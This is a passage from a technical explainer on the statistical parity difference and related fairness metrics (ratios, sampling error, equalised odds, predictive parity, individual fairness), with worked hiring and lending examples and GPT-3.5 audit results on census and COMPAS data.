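Normalising also has drawbacks. Žliobaitė uses the same divisor for gaps in either direction, although the two bounds usually differ. In the example with 80 shortlisted résumés, giving every place to the comparison group would produce a normalised value of 0.40/0.10 = 4. Dividing a positive SPD by the upper bound instead keeps the result between −1 and +1. The normalised figure also does not show how many people the gap affects, and it is unstable when the model selects very few people. If a model selects one person out of 1,000, the result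 is always −1 or +1. Žliobaitė recommends normalising for comparing classifiers with different selection rates. If the number of places is fixed, the raw difference is enough.

### Difference or ratio

The selection-rate ratio, or disparate impact, is the comparison group's selection rate divided by the reference group's. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* applies it to the loan example from the previous section, where it is about 0.83. The ratio has no upper limit and is undefined if the model selects nobody from the reference group.

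Two models can have the same SPD and very different ratios.

| Comparison rate | Reference rate | SPD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.17 |

In these two rows, both models select five fewer people per hundred from the comparison group than from the reference group. A member of the comparison group is nine tenths as likely to be selected as a member of the reference group under the first model, and one sixth as likely under the second. So the difference and the ratio are not generally interchangeable, although Mahoney and colleagues wrote that the two versions of AIF360's metrics "essentially convey the same information" and that users could therefore pick whichever they found more comfortable.

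Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out when the two disagree. They define the ratio gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, so that 0 means parity for both measures. It follows that

ratio gap = absolute difference / larger rate

The ratio gap is the difference divided by the larger rate, which is at most 1, so the ratio gap is never smaller than the difference. A limit on the ratio therefore also limits the difference. If the smaller rate is at least 0.8 times the larger, the rates can't be more than 0.2 apart. But a small difference doesn't guarantee a ratio near 1. For example, rates of 0 and 0.05 differ by only 0.05 and have a ratio of 0, the lowest possible.

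They also derived how far the ratio can vary when both rates lie in a known range. If the range is *l* to *h* and the absolute difference is *d*, the ratio gap is between *d*/*h* and *d*/(*l* + *d*). With a difference of 0.05 and both rates between 0.55 and 0.95, the smaller rate is between 92% and 95% of the larger, so the difference nearly determines the ratio. With the same difference and both rates between 0.01 and 0.41, the smaller rate could be from 17% to 88% of the larger. The difference and the ratio therefore disagree most when rates are close to zero.

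Yeh and colleagues then drew 1.5 million random logistic regression models for each experimental setting, using criminal-risk data and a collection of political statements labelled true or false. They compared accuracy and error rates between groups, rather than selection rates. For accuracy, which mostly stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, the difference and ratio changed nearly together. For error rates, which ranged from 0 to 1, they often diverged. Removing the group from the model's inputs kept differences in error rates small, but the ratio gap could still take any value from 0 to 1. A limit on the difference can therefore be easy to meet even when nobody has tried to make the model fair.

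They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference, and say that reporting both is even better. The difference seems to be popular partly out of habit. When they asked five teams that had recently published fairness papers why they had used it, all five said that earlier work had used it.

Their algebra holds for any two rates, including selection rates, but the ratio they prefer depends heavily on which label counts as favourable. In the second row of the table, the ratio of selection rates is 0.17, but the ratio of rejection rates (0.99 and 0.94) is 1.05. An auditor who computes the ratio on the more common label can therefore make a sixfold disparity in selection rates look trivial. Switching labels changes only the sign of the difference.

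The ratio is also less stable than SPD when a model selects few files. If the second model read 100 files from each group, it selected one from the comparison group and six from the other. Selecting one more from the comparison group would double the ratio to 0.33 but move SPD only from −0.05 to −0.04.

Results in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) show how much the choice matters on real data. Barach trained logistic regression models on the census records and on COMPAS, a set of criminal-risk records in which a low-risk prediction is the favourable outcome. The lower bounds here follow from Barach's reported group shares and selection rates.

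| Data and groups | Selection rate | SPD | Lowest possible SPD | Share of that bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, non-white minus white | 0.128 | −0.087 | −0.15 | 58% | 0.386 |
| Census, women minus men | 0.128 | −0.170 | −0.19 | 89% | 0.078 |
| COMPAS, African-American minus Caucasian | 0.605 | −0.272 | −0.66 | 41% | 0.645 |

The COMPAS model has the widest gap by SPD but the mildest by the ratio or the share of the bound. On those two measures, the gap between men and women in the census data is the most severe. The racial gap in the census data lies inside the ±0.1 band, although non-white people got the favourable label at well under half the rate for white people.

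### Sampling error with two groups

If an auditor has every decision that a model made last month, the SPD for that month has no sampling error. Sampling error arises when the auditor uses those decisions to estimate the SPD for a wider group, such as one that includes next month's applicants. Another batch of decisions from the same source would give a somewhat different SPD, even with the same model.

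For two independent random samples of *n*₁ comparison items and *n*₂ reference items, the estimated standard error is

**SE = √( *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*₁ + *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₂ )**

and an approximate 95% confidence interval is SPD ± 1.96 × SE. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proves a large-sample result of this kind for the gap between an intersectional group, defined by two or more characteristics such as race and sex, and everyone else. The formula doesn't apply when the model reads the same texts under both group labels, a design that usually has a smaller error.

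For the 200 résumés per group from earlier sections, the standard error is 0.050 and the interval runs from −0.198 to −0.002, which only just excludes zero. With 9 of 20 in one group and 11 of 20 in the other, SPD is still −0.10, but the interval runs from −0.41 to +0.21, so the data are compatible with a large gap in either direction.

The next table shows how the standard error shrinks as the sample grows when both selection rates are near 0.5. Its last column is the average absolute gap that chance alone produces when the true gap is zero, about 0.8 times the standard error.

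| Items per group | 95% margin | Average absolute gap if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.31 | 0.126 |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 0.056 |
| 400 | ±0.07 | 0.028 |
| 1,570 | ±0.035 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | 0.006 |

Halving the error takes four times as many items. The last column matters because many tools report the gap without its sign. Taking the absolute value stops positive and negative errors from canceling out over repeated samples, so an unsigned gap is too large on average. With 100 items per group, a true gap of 0.05 will be reported as about 0.07 on average. The excess shrinks as the true gap grows relative to the standard error.

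TrustyAI suggests that an SPD inside the ±0.1 band "can be attributed to other factors, such as sample size". Whether that is reasonable depends on the sample size. With 10,000 items per group, chance is not a plausible explanation for an SPD of −0.09. With 100 per group, the measured SPD will fall outside the band about 16% of the time for a model with no true gap, and inside it about 24% of the time for a model with a true SPD of −0.15.

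Auditors can choose a sample size by deciding which gap they need to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05 with the usual 5% significance test, at rates near 0.5, the number of items needed per group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 390 items per group, and detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 9,800. Failing to detect a gap doesn't show that there isn't one. To show that any gap is small, an auditor can set a margin and check that the whole confidence interval falls inside it. Zhang and Chu use a test of this type, which in effect checks whether a 90% interval lies within ±0.05. If the true gap is zero, an 80% chance of passing this test requires about 1,710 items per group.

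The smaller group largely determines the precision. With rates near 0.5, an audit of 950 reference items and 50 comparison items has a standard error of 0.073. An audit of 100 items from each group has a standard error of 0.071, with only a fifth as many items in total. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) therefore proposes the minimum number of samples per group as the natural measure of sample size for this purpose. One practical reason is that a model's owner might manipulate the proportions of the groups.

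The standard formula is unreliable when a group has few selections. If a model selects none of 50 comparison items, *c*(1 − *c*) is zero, as if that group's rate were known exactly. But a model with a true selection rate of 5% would select none of 50 items about 8% of the time. Zhang and Chu had this problem with the model that selected 0.094% of records, and some of their significance results depended on which variance formula they used.

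Sampling error also makes a pass-or-fail line hard to justify. In one of Zhang and Chu's audits, the same 4-billion-parameter model judged whether people had high incomes. After the researchers weighted the records to represent California's population, the gap between men and women was 0.04999, just under their limit of 0.05. Switching to a faster form of arithmetic raised the gap to 0.0501 on one graphics processor and 0.0503 on another, so the model failed. The standard error was 0.0062, many times larger than either change.

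### More than two groups

When an audit covers several groups, Fairlearn and similar tools report the largest selection rate minus the smallest. This figure is also too large on average, and more so as groups are added. Each group's observed rate is its true rate plus a chance error. The highest observed rate tends to have a positive error and the lowest a negative one, which widens the gap between them. With more groups, extreme errors are more likely.

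If the total number of items is fixed, adding groups also makes each group smaller, so its rate is noisier. The table separates the two effects. It assumes every group has a true selection rate of 0.5, so the true gap is always zero.

| Number of groups | Average gap with 100 items in each group | Average gap with 1,000 items in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
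| 20 | 0.187 | 0.264 |

With ten groups of 100, the average result is well outside the ±0.1 band even though the model treats all ten alike.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including the largest-minus-smallest gap. When they divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, the bias rose with the number of groups. They point out that this pattern depends on the even split, since the bias can be larger for a characteristic with a few very unequal groups than for one with many equal groups. Small groups are common in practice. In the census data, some combinations of race and sex have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one.

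Comparisons between characteristics can therefore mislead. A model may seem more biased by language than by age simply because the data contain 40 languages and 15 age bands.

As an alternative, Lum and colleagues measure the variance of the groups' rates and subtract the average squared standard error, which is the variance that chance would produce. For ten groups of 100 that all have a true rate of 0.5, the observed variance averages 0.0025 and the average squared standard error is about the same, so the corrected value is close to the true variance of zero.

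Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate an interval, makes the bias worse. It draws new samples at random from the observed data and recalculates the result each time. The observed rates already contain chance differences, and resampling adds more, which nearly doubles the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated groups with identical true rates. In 1,000 attempts, none of the ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance contained the true value of zero. After a second correction for the resampling, more than 99% of the intervals contained it.

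Significance tests have a similar problem. Testing the highest group against the lowest on the same records that identified them gives p-values that are too small, as Zhang and Chu note of one of their own tests. With five groups of the same size and the same true rate, such a test reports a significant gap more than a quarter of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The simplest correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of possible pairs, which is ten for five groups. An auditor who chooses the two groups before seeing the results doesn't need this correction.

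### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A language model can give different answers to the same item on different runs, especially if it picks its words partly at random. Repeating each item averages out this noise, but it doesn't replace a larger sample of items. Suppose each item has its own probability of getting the favourable label. Let *V* be the variance of those probabilities across a group's items, and *W* the average variance between runs for a single item. With *n* items and *m* runs of each, the variance of the group's selection rate is

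*V*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*)

More runs reduce only the second term. With 100 items per group, *V* = 0.20 and *W* = 0.05, one run gives a 95% margin of ±0.139 for SPD, and ten runs give ±0.126. An auditor who mistakenly counted the ten runs as 1,000 separate items per group would get ±0.044. Counting several records from one person as independent causes the same kind of error. In Zhang and Chu's hospital data, 13,998 patients had 19,938 stays. Intervals calculated with the patient as the unit were up to 1.7 times as wide as those calculated with each stay as a separate unit.

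Run-to-run noise can be close to zero. Zhang and Chu read the model's scores for the two allowed labels instead of generating text, and a second run under the same settings always gave the same decisions. A third run of a 24-billion-parameter model changed four of 20,000 employment decisions in one configuration and none in another.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. When Zhang and Chu served the same 24-billion-parameter model in FP8, an 8-bit number format that reduces computing costs, the gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, which moved it from failing the 0.05 limit to passing. The original gap's interval, 0.043 to 0.070, included the limit, so sampling error alone made the original result uncertain. FP8 also raised the overall selection rate from 45% to 54%. When they made both versions select the same number of people, the FP8 gap was 0.0541,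 so most of the apparent improvement came from selecting more people. The interval for the remaining change included zero.

Rewording the prompt adds another source of variation, which a larger sample of items doesn't reduce. Suppose five wordings, tried on the same résumés, give SPDs of −0.12, −0.08, −0.06, −0.02 and +0.03, an average of −0.05. If the five are a fair sample of the wordings people might use, a 95% interval for the average over all such wordings runs from about −0.12 to +0.02. That interval still leaves out the sampling error from the résumés, because anything unusual about those résumés can affect all five results. To include both sources of error, an auditor can resample the wordings and the résumés together, keeping each résumé's answers as a set. If an organisation has already settled on one wording, it needs only the interval for that wording, because the other four don't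 affect its applicants.

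## How it relates to parity measures that use the correct answers

A model that shortlisted exactly the résumés the recruiters had marked as suitable would make no errors by their standard. Its SPD would still be −0.15, because the recruiters marked 25% of the comparison group and 40% of the reference group as suitable. The model in the example has an SPD of −0.10 and makes errors at slightly different rates in the two groups. With true labels, an auditor can calculate how much of an SPD comes from different base rates and how much from different error rates.

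### Splitting SPD into base rates and error rates

For one group, let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate. Truly favourable items make up a share *b* of the group, and the model selects a share *t* of them. The other items make up 1 − *b*, and the model selects a share *f* of those. Therefore

selection rate = *b t* + (1 − *b*) *f*

For the comparison group's résumés, this is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45.

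SPD is the comparison group's value of this expression minus the reference group's. Write Δ for a gap (comparison minus reference) and a bar for the plain average of the two groups' values. To get the gap in a product, multiply the average of each factor by the gap in the other, and add the results:

Δ(*b t*) = *t̄* Δ*b* + *b̄* Δ*t*

Δ((1 − *b*) *f*) = −*f̄* Δ*b* + (1 − *b̄*) Δ*f*

Adding the two lines gives

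**SPD = (mean TPR − mean FPR) × base-rate gap + mean base rate × TPR gap + (1 − mean base rate) × FPR gap**

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For the résumés, the parts are as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates | (0.875 − 0.325) × (0.25 − 0.40) | −0.0825 |
| True positive rates | 0.325 × (0.90 − 0.85) | +0.0163 |
| False positive rates | 0.675 × (0.30 − 0.35) | −0.0338 |
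| SPD | | −0.1000 |

Most of the gap comes from the recruiters' marks. The model is slightly better at finding suitable people in the comparison group, but it shortlists unsuitable people from the reference group more often.

The split is exact but not unique. The base-rate part would be −0.075 using the reference group's error rates instead of the averages, and −0.090 using the comparison group's. The split also doesn't identify causes. If the recruiters underrated the comparison group, the base-rate part includes their bias.

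The base-rate gap is multiplied by mean TPR minus mean FPR, which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right. The SPD of a more accurate model therefore includes more of the base-rate gap, so improving a model can widen its SPD. The next table shows this for base rates of 0.3 in the comparison group and 0.5 in the reference group.

| Model | Comparison TPR, FPR | Reference TPR, FPR | Selection rates | SPD |
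|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.34 and 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.90, 0.33 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 |
| Perfect | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.30 and 0.50 | −0.20 |

The model with equal selection rates has to make more mistakes in one group. With 100 people per group, it selects 27 of the 30 suitable people in the comparison group, so it needs another 23 from the 70 unsuitable people to reach 50. In the reference group, it selects only 5 of the 50 unsuitable people. It could instead lower the reference group's selection rate to 0.34, but with the false positive rate still at 0.10, this would cut that group's true positive rate from 0.90 to 0.58.

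For any model, a group's error rate is at least the absolute difference between its selection rate and its base rate. If both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the gap between their base rates, which is 0.20 here. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* cites a similar bound by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon.

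In *Differential Parity*, Yu, Xi and Shetty propose comparing the model's gap with the gap in a reference set of decisions, such as the true labels. They call equality of the two gaps "relative statistical parity". The perfect model meets it. The model with equal error rates misses it by −0.16 − (−0.20) = +0.04, because its errors shrink the gap between the groups. The two sets of decisions can cover different people, but in that paper's tests the comparison missed real differences more often than a method that compares decisions on the same people.

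### Four measures that need true labels

Equalised odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity requires this only of the true positive rate. In hiring, equal opportunity means that suitable people have the same chance of selection in every group, though unsuitable people's chances may differ between groups.

Predictive parity conditions on the model's label instead of the true one. Among the items the model selects, the share that are truly favourable must be the same in every group. An employer who looks only at the shortlist would notice a violation, because shortlisted people from one group would turn out to be suitable less often.

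Calibration applies to scores. A model is calibrated by group if, in every group, 70% of the items with a score of 0.7 are truly favourable, and likewise for every other score.

The first two models in the table compare as follows on the measures that use labels.

| Measure | Equal error rates (comparison, reference) | Equal selection rates (comparison, reference) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.34, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
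| Equal opportunity | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Equalised odds | Holds | Fails: false positive rates of 0.33, 0.10 |
| Predictive parity | 0.79, 0.90 | 0.54, 0.90 |

Error rates use fewer items than selection rates, so they are noisier. Fairlearn reduces equalised odds to one number by taking the larger of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. On the 18 predictions for which its parity difference was 0.25, the equalised odds difference is 1.0, the highest possible. A hand count shows that this result depends on only three items. The model selected both of group a's unfavourable items and didn't select the only unfavourable item in group b.

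### Which can hold when selection rates are equal

Equalised odds can't hold alongside an SPD of zero if the base rates differ, unless the model is useless. When both groups have the same *t* and *f*, the last two terms of the split disappear, leaving

SPD = (*t* − *f*) × base-rate gap

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or *t* = *f*. If *t* = *f*, the model selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, as a lottery would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* illustrates the choices with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. In this example, 10% of 2,000 younger applicants would repay on time, compared with a third of 6,000 more experienced workers.

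| Preselection | True positive rates (younger, experienced) | False positive rates | Selection rates | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than a lottery | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0 |
| Equal error rates | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.34, 0.43 | −0.09 |
| Equal selection and true positive rates | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0 |
| Equal selection and false positive rates | 0.80, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0 |

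On a graph of *t* against *f*, the pairs possible for a group at a fixed selection rate *q* lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the base rate. The lines for two groups with different base rates cross only at *t* = *f* = *q*. The proof requires the true label to have only two values. If the true labels are approve, refer and decline, a model can select 90%, 50% and 10% of the cases with those labels, respectively, in both groups. It will then select half of a group whose label shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and also half of a group whose shares are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

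As the third row shows, a model can satisfy equal opportunity with an SPD of zero, but its false positive rates are then unequal. Sometimes this does little harm. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) describes a school that uses a model to offer tutoring to pupils at risk of failing. The school might want to select privileged and underprivileged pupils at equal rates and also avoid passing over pupils who badly need help. The false positives are pupils who get tutoring they didn't need.

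Predictive parity can also hold when SPD is zero and the base rates differ. Suppose the base rate is 0.3 in the comparison group and 0.5 in the reference group, and a model selects 30 of 100 people from each group, 27 of them suitable. Both SPD and the gap in predictive parity are zero. But among the 70 people rejected from each group, 3 are suitable in the comparison group and 23 in the reference group. The share of suitable people among the rejected could be the same in both groups only if the base rates were equal, because each group's base rate is the average of its shares among the selected and the rejected, weighted by the selection rate.

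When base rates differ, calibrated scores can produce an SPD of zero at some cut-offs but not at all of them. Suppose 40% of the comparison group score 0.6 and the rest score 0.1, while 40% of the reference group score 0.8 and the rest score 0.3. If the scores are calibrated, the base rates are 0.30 and 0.50. A cut-off of 0.5 selects 40% of each group, but a cut-off of 0.7 selects 40% of the reference group and nobody from the comparison group. For SPD to be zero at every cut-off, the two groups would need the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average score, which equals the base rate when scores are calibrated.

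Equalised odds and predictive parity conflict with each other as well. A formula that Bell and colleagues take from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova shows why. If *v* is the share of selected items that are truly favourable, then

*f* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but different *b*, their false positive rates must differ unless the model selects no unsuitable items. Much of the debate about COMPAS, the criminal-risk tool behind the records mentioned earlier, concerned this conflict. Its developers designed it to meet predictive parity, but a later investigation found that it wrongly flagged African American defendants as high risk more often than Caucasian defendants.

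These results concern exact equality, and many auditors accept small gaps. Bell and colleagues studied false positive rates, false negative rates (1 minus the true positive rate) and predictive parity. By allowing a small margin on each, they found many possible models that met all three, even when base rates differed moderately, and experiments on five real data sets supported this. They didn't analyse SPD in this way, but the split gives a corresponding limit. If SPD, the TPR gap and the FPR gap may each be as large as δ in either direction, then

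mean TPR − mean FPR ≤ 2δ / |base-rate gap|

With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a δ of 0.05, the limit on the difference between the true and false positive rates is 0.5. The model with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has a difference of 0.8, so it would need a δ of at least 0.08 to meet all three conditions with that accuracy. With base rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the conflict nearly disappears. True positive rates of 0.90 and 0.86 and false positive rates of 0.12 and 0.08 give an SPD of about −0.04, so all three gaps are within 0.05. The reply that approximate fairness is possible is therefore convincing for small base-rate gaps but less so for large ones.

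Requiring equal true positive rates, known as equal opportunity, can reduce accuracy, just as requiring equal selection rates can. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) proved that for some data no model that meets equal opportunity is more accurate than giving everyone the same label. This can happen when people with identical inputs have different true labels. In one of their constructed examples, the best unrestricted model is right 68.75% of the time, but no model that meets equal opportunity can beat the 65% accuracy of always answering yes.

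### Conditional statistical parity and the Berkeley admissions

Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the department they applied to. The auditor computes one SPD for each department.

In the 1973 Berkeley admissions, men had a higher overall admission rate largely because women applied to more competitive departments. Four of the 85 departments had a bias against women, and Fairlearn reports that six had a bias against men.

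SPD can be split by department in the same way. One part is the gap within each department, weighted by the average share of applicants who chose it. The other part comes from the two groups' different choices of department. In the earlier example of two job openings that each accepted both groups equally, the second part accounts for the whole SPD of −0.36. Equalised odds is conditional parity with the true label as the condition. Replacing the departments with "suitable" and "unsuitable" gives the formula at the start of this section.

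Whether the conditional figure is more informative depends on the condition. If an employer requires a degree that the job doesn't need, and fewer people in one group have degrees, comparing only graduates hides the effect of the requirement. The Berkeley figures show that most departments didn't favour men among their own applicants, but not why women chose different departments or whether the university had provided too few places in those departments.

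If an auditor tested 85 departments separately at the 5% level, about four would show a significant gap by chance. The ten departments with significant gaps at Berkeley, counting gaps in either direction, are therefore weaker evidence of bias within departments than they seem.

### Fairness to individuals

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which hires carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, has 100 applicants from each group, 40 of them suitable, and hires 20 from each. The statistical parity difference is then zero. In the reference group, 18 of the 20 people hired are suitable. In the comparison group, where the company chooses at random, 8 are. A suitable applicant therefore has a 45% chance of being hired in the reference group and a 20% chance in the comparison group. For an unsuitable applicant, the chances are 3.3% and 20%. Because the base rates are equal,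 these two gaps cancel out when weighted by the shares of suitable and unsuitable applicants: 0.4 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 0.167 = 0. This can happen without intent, since a company that has mostly hired from one group may simply be better at judging its members.

Dwork and colleagues gave three examples of the same weakness. In one, a group's culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the other group does the opposite. An organisation that looks for talent by selecting economics students can take equal shares of both groups and still choose the less talented students from the first, because it ignores group membership.

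In their next example, an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting that group later. They mention a milder version in which firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. The last example is an advertisement aimed at members of one group who are likely to want the product and members of another who are very unlikely to. Both groups see it equally often, but nearly everyone who clicks belongs to the first group.

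Their alternative, now called individual fairness, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. It uses a distance from 0 to 1 for how much any two people differ for the task, and their chances of selection must not differ by more than that distance. Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 could have chances of 0.60 and 0.70, but not 0.60 and 0.80. The model has to give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, because a strict cut-off would give opposite results to two nearly identical people on either side of it. *Machine learning fairness notions* applies the idea to a small sample of job applicants in which the selection rate is 0.33 for both men and women. SPD is zero, but for several pairs the predictions differ by more than the applicants do.

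Individual fairness sometimes guarantees nearly equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues proved that the absolute SPD can't exceed the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that people would have to move to turn one group's mix into the other's. Suppose all suitable people are at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from all unsuitable people. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a fifth of one group would have to move a distance of 1, so the limit is 0.20, which is also the perfect classifier's absolute SPD. Under this distance, individual fairness also implies equalised odds, since everyone with the same true label must have the same chance of selection.

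Dwork and colleagues call finding the right distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they expect that people would in practice use society's best current approximation. Someone has to decide whether a gap in employment or a non-standard dialect makes two applicants different. If the chosen distance reflects a prejudice, a model can satisfy the definition and still act on that prejudice.

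### When equal selection rates are the right aim

One argument for equal selection rates is that the labels treated as correct may reflect past injustice. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of them suitable, but recruiters overlooked 20 of the suitable people in the comparison group. The recorded base rates are then 0.3 for the comparison group and 0.5 for the other. A model that exactly reproduces the recruiters' decisions satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels, although it selects only 60% of the comparison group's suitable people. Its SPD is −0.20, which shows the gap. Yu and colleagues likewise argue that equalised odds may miss bias in models trained on biased human decisions, because the labels used for the check contain the same bias.

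This argument assumes that the groups are equal in what the label is supposed to measure, which the data alone can't establish. Yu and colleagues discuss earlier research in which annotators, and models trained on their work, labelled posts in African American English as hate speech more often than other posts. The annotators may have been biased, or the posts may have differed in offensiveness, and the labels can't distinguish these explanations. The assumption is more doubtful for some labels than others. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* treats records of loan repayment as potentially free of discrimination, but warns that past hiring decisions might not be.

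Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from Reuben Binns in which records show that women repay loans less often than men. The records may misstate how reliable women are because lenders allowed men more delays. Or women may really have found repayment harder because they were more often single parents. In that case the records are accurate, and the argument for equal rates depends instead on the assumption that the groups started with equal potential and that unjust conditions caused the difference.

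Dwork and colleagues see a similar idea behind affirmative action. If unequal access to resources has left potential undeveloped, it may be fairer to compare one group's strongest members with the other's strongest members than with those who have the same record. They suggest requiring equal rates between groups while treating similar people similarly within each group. This also prevents an organisation from meeting the target by deliberately choosing poorly.

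But unjust causes don't always justify equal rates. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a severe congenital disorder that is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A prenatal treatment cures it but causes regular migraines, and a test identifies affected fetuses without error. The group with more cases is treated at a higher rate, so SPD isn't zero. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to leave an affected child untreated or treat a healthy one. Either would harm someone without benefiting anyone. The example requires a perfect test and a treatment that benefits only those who need it, but it refutes the general rule that unjust differences call for equal rates.

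Another argument for equal rates is that some goods should be shared equally even when the labels contain no errors or injustice. Hertweck and colleagues describe rescue drones sent out after a flood. One group lives mainly in a dense city, where each flight is likelier to save someone, and the other lives mainly in the suburbs. A system that maximises lives saved might make rescue ten times as likely for the city group. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the two groups' chances should be closer, although they accept that this has to be balanced against saving more lives. The argument is strong for rescue but hard to apply to the prenatal treatment, because nobody has a claim to a treatment that would only harm them.

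The main objection to equal selection rates is that they ignore relevant differences between people and can harm the group they are meant to help. Suppose the two groups with base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 are loan applicants, and "suitable" means that they would repay. With equal error rates, the lender approves 34 of 100 applicants in the comparison group, of whom 7 default. Raising the group's selection rate to 50% to match the other group adds 16 loans. Only 3 of the rejected applicants would repay, so at least 13 of the 16 new borrowers will default. If default leaves them with debts and a worse credit record, most of the new borrowers are worse off than if the lender had refused them. Liu, Dean and colleagues, in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, found that common fairness criteria do not in general improve a group's situation over time and can worsen it, even in a model with only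 one round of feedback.

This objection depends on accurate labels and on a mistaken approval being harmful. It has little force for a shortlist, where a mistaken approval gives an unsuitable applicant a wasted interview. It also fails if the labels are wrong in the way the recruiters' were. If half of the comparison group would really repay, 20 of the 70 people recorded as bad risks would repay, and all 16 extra loans could go to people like them. The same change in the selection rate can therefore harm people or correct an injustice, and neither SPD nor the error rates show which. To find out, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay.

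## Studies on test sets with known answers

An auditor can calculate error rates as well as SPD by running a model on records that already have true labels. Researchers have done this with census files, criminal records, online comments, biographies and reports of armed conflict. These are real cases, so the groups differ in more than group membership. In census records, for example, more men than women have high incomes, and the two groups tend to work in different occupations. SPD on such data can reflect these differences, the model's errors, or both.

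### Early tests of GPT-3.5

Many of these studies use Adult, the 1994 US census records used in several earlier examples. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, wrote each record as a list of features and asked GPT-3.5 whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also asked it to rate bank customers in the German Credit data as good or bad risks, and to predict from COMPAS records whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Their first experiment was zero-shot, meaning that the prompts contained no solved examples.

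| Data and groups | Accuracy (comparison, reference) | Selection rates | SPD | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women minus men | 0.898, 0.742 | 0.065, 0.464 | −0.399 | −0.483 |
| German Credit, women minus men | 0.471, 0.556 | 0.980, 0.984 | −0.004 | +0.028 |
| COMPAS, African American minus others | 0.657, 0.663 | 0.395, 0.817 | −0.423 | −0.334 |

These figures are enough to work out the base rates. Adding a group's accuracy to its selection rate counts correct selections twice, and incorrect selections and correct rejections once. The total is therefore 1 − *b* + 2*bt*, where *b* is the base rate and *t* the true positive rate, so

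**base rate = (accuracy + selection rate − 1) / (2 × true positive rate − 1)**

On Adult, the true positive rates were 0.357 for women and 0.840 for men, which gives base rates of about 0.13 and 0.30. From these, the false positive rates are about 0.02 for women and 0.30 for men. These are the shares of women and men without a high income whom GPT-3.5 labelled "high income". The formula for splitting SPD then gives the following parts.

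| Part of the Adult gap | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Base rates | −0.076 |
| True positive rates | −0.104 |
| False positive rates | −0.219 |
| SPD | −0.399 |

A perfect classifier would have had an SPD of about −0.17 on these records, so about four fifths of the gap comes from errors that differ between men and women. This supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-3.5 treated the two groups very differently, although accuracy alone would have suggested that the model served women better.

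Removing sex from the prompt shrank the SPD on Adult to −0.287, though other features, such as the role of husband or wife, still indicated the person's sex. Removing race from the COMPAS prompt shrank the SPD on that dataset from −0.423 to −0.239.

The COMPAS gap also comes mostly from errors. With "did not reoffend" as the favourable label, a conventional classifier's results on the same data imply base rates of about 0.49 for African Americans and 0.61 for others. If so, the difference in base rates accounts for less than 0.05 of the gap. However, the records included the COMPAS tool's risk rating, so GPT-3.5 may have copied some of the disparity from it.

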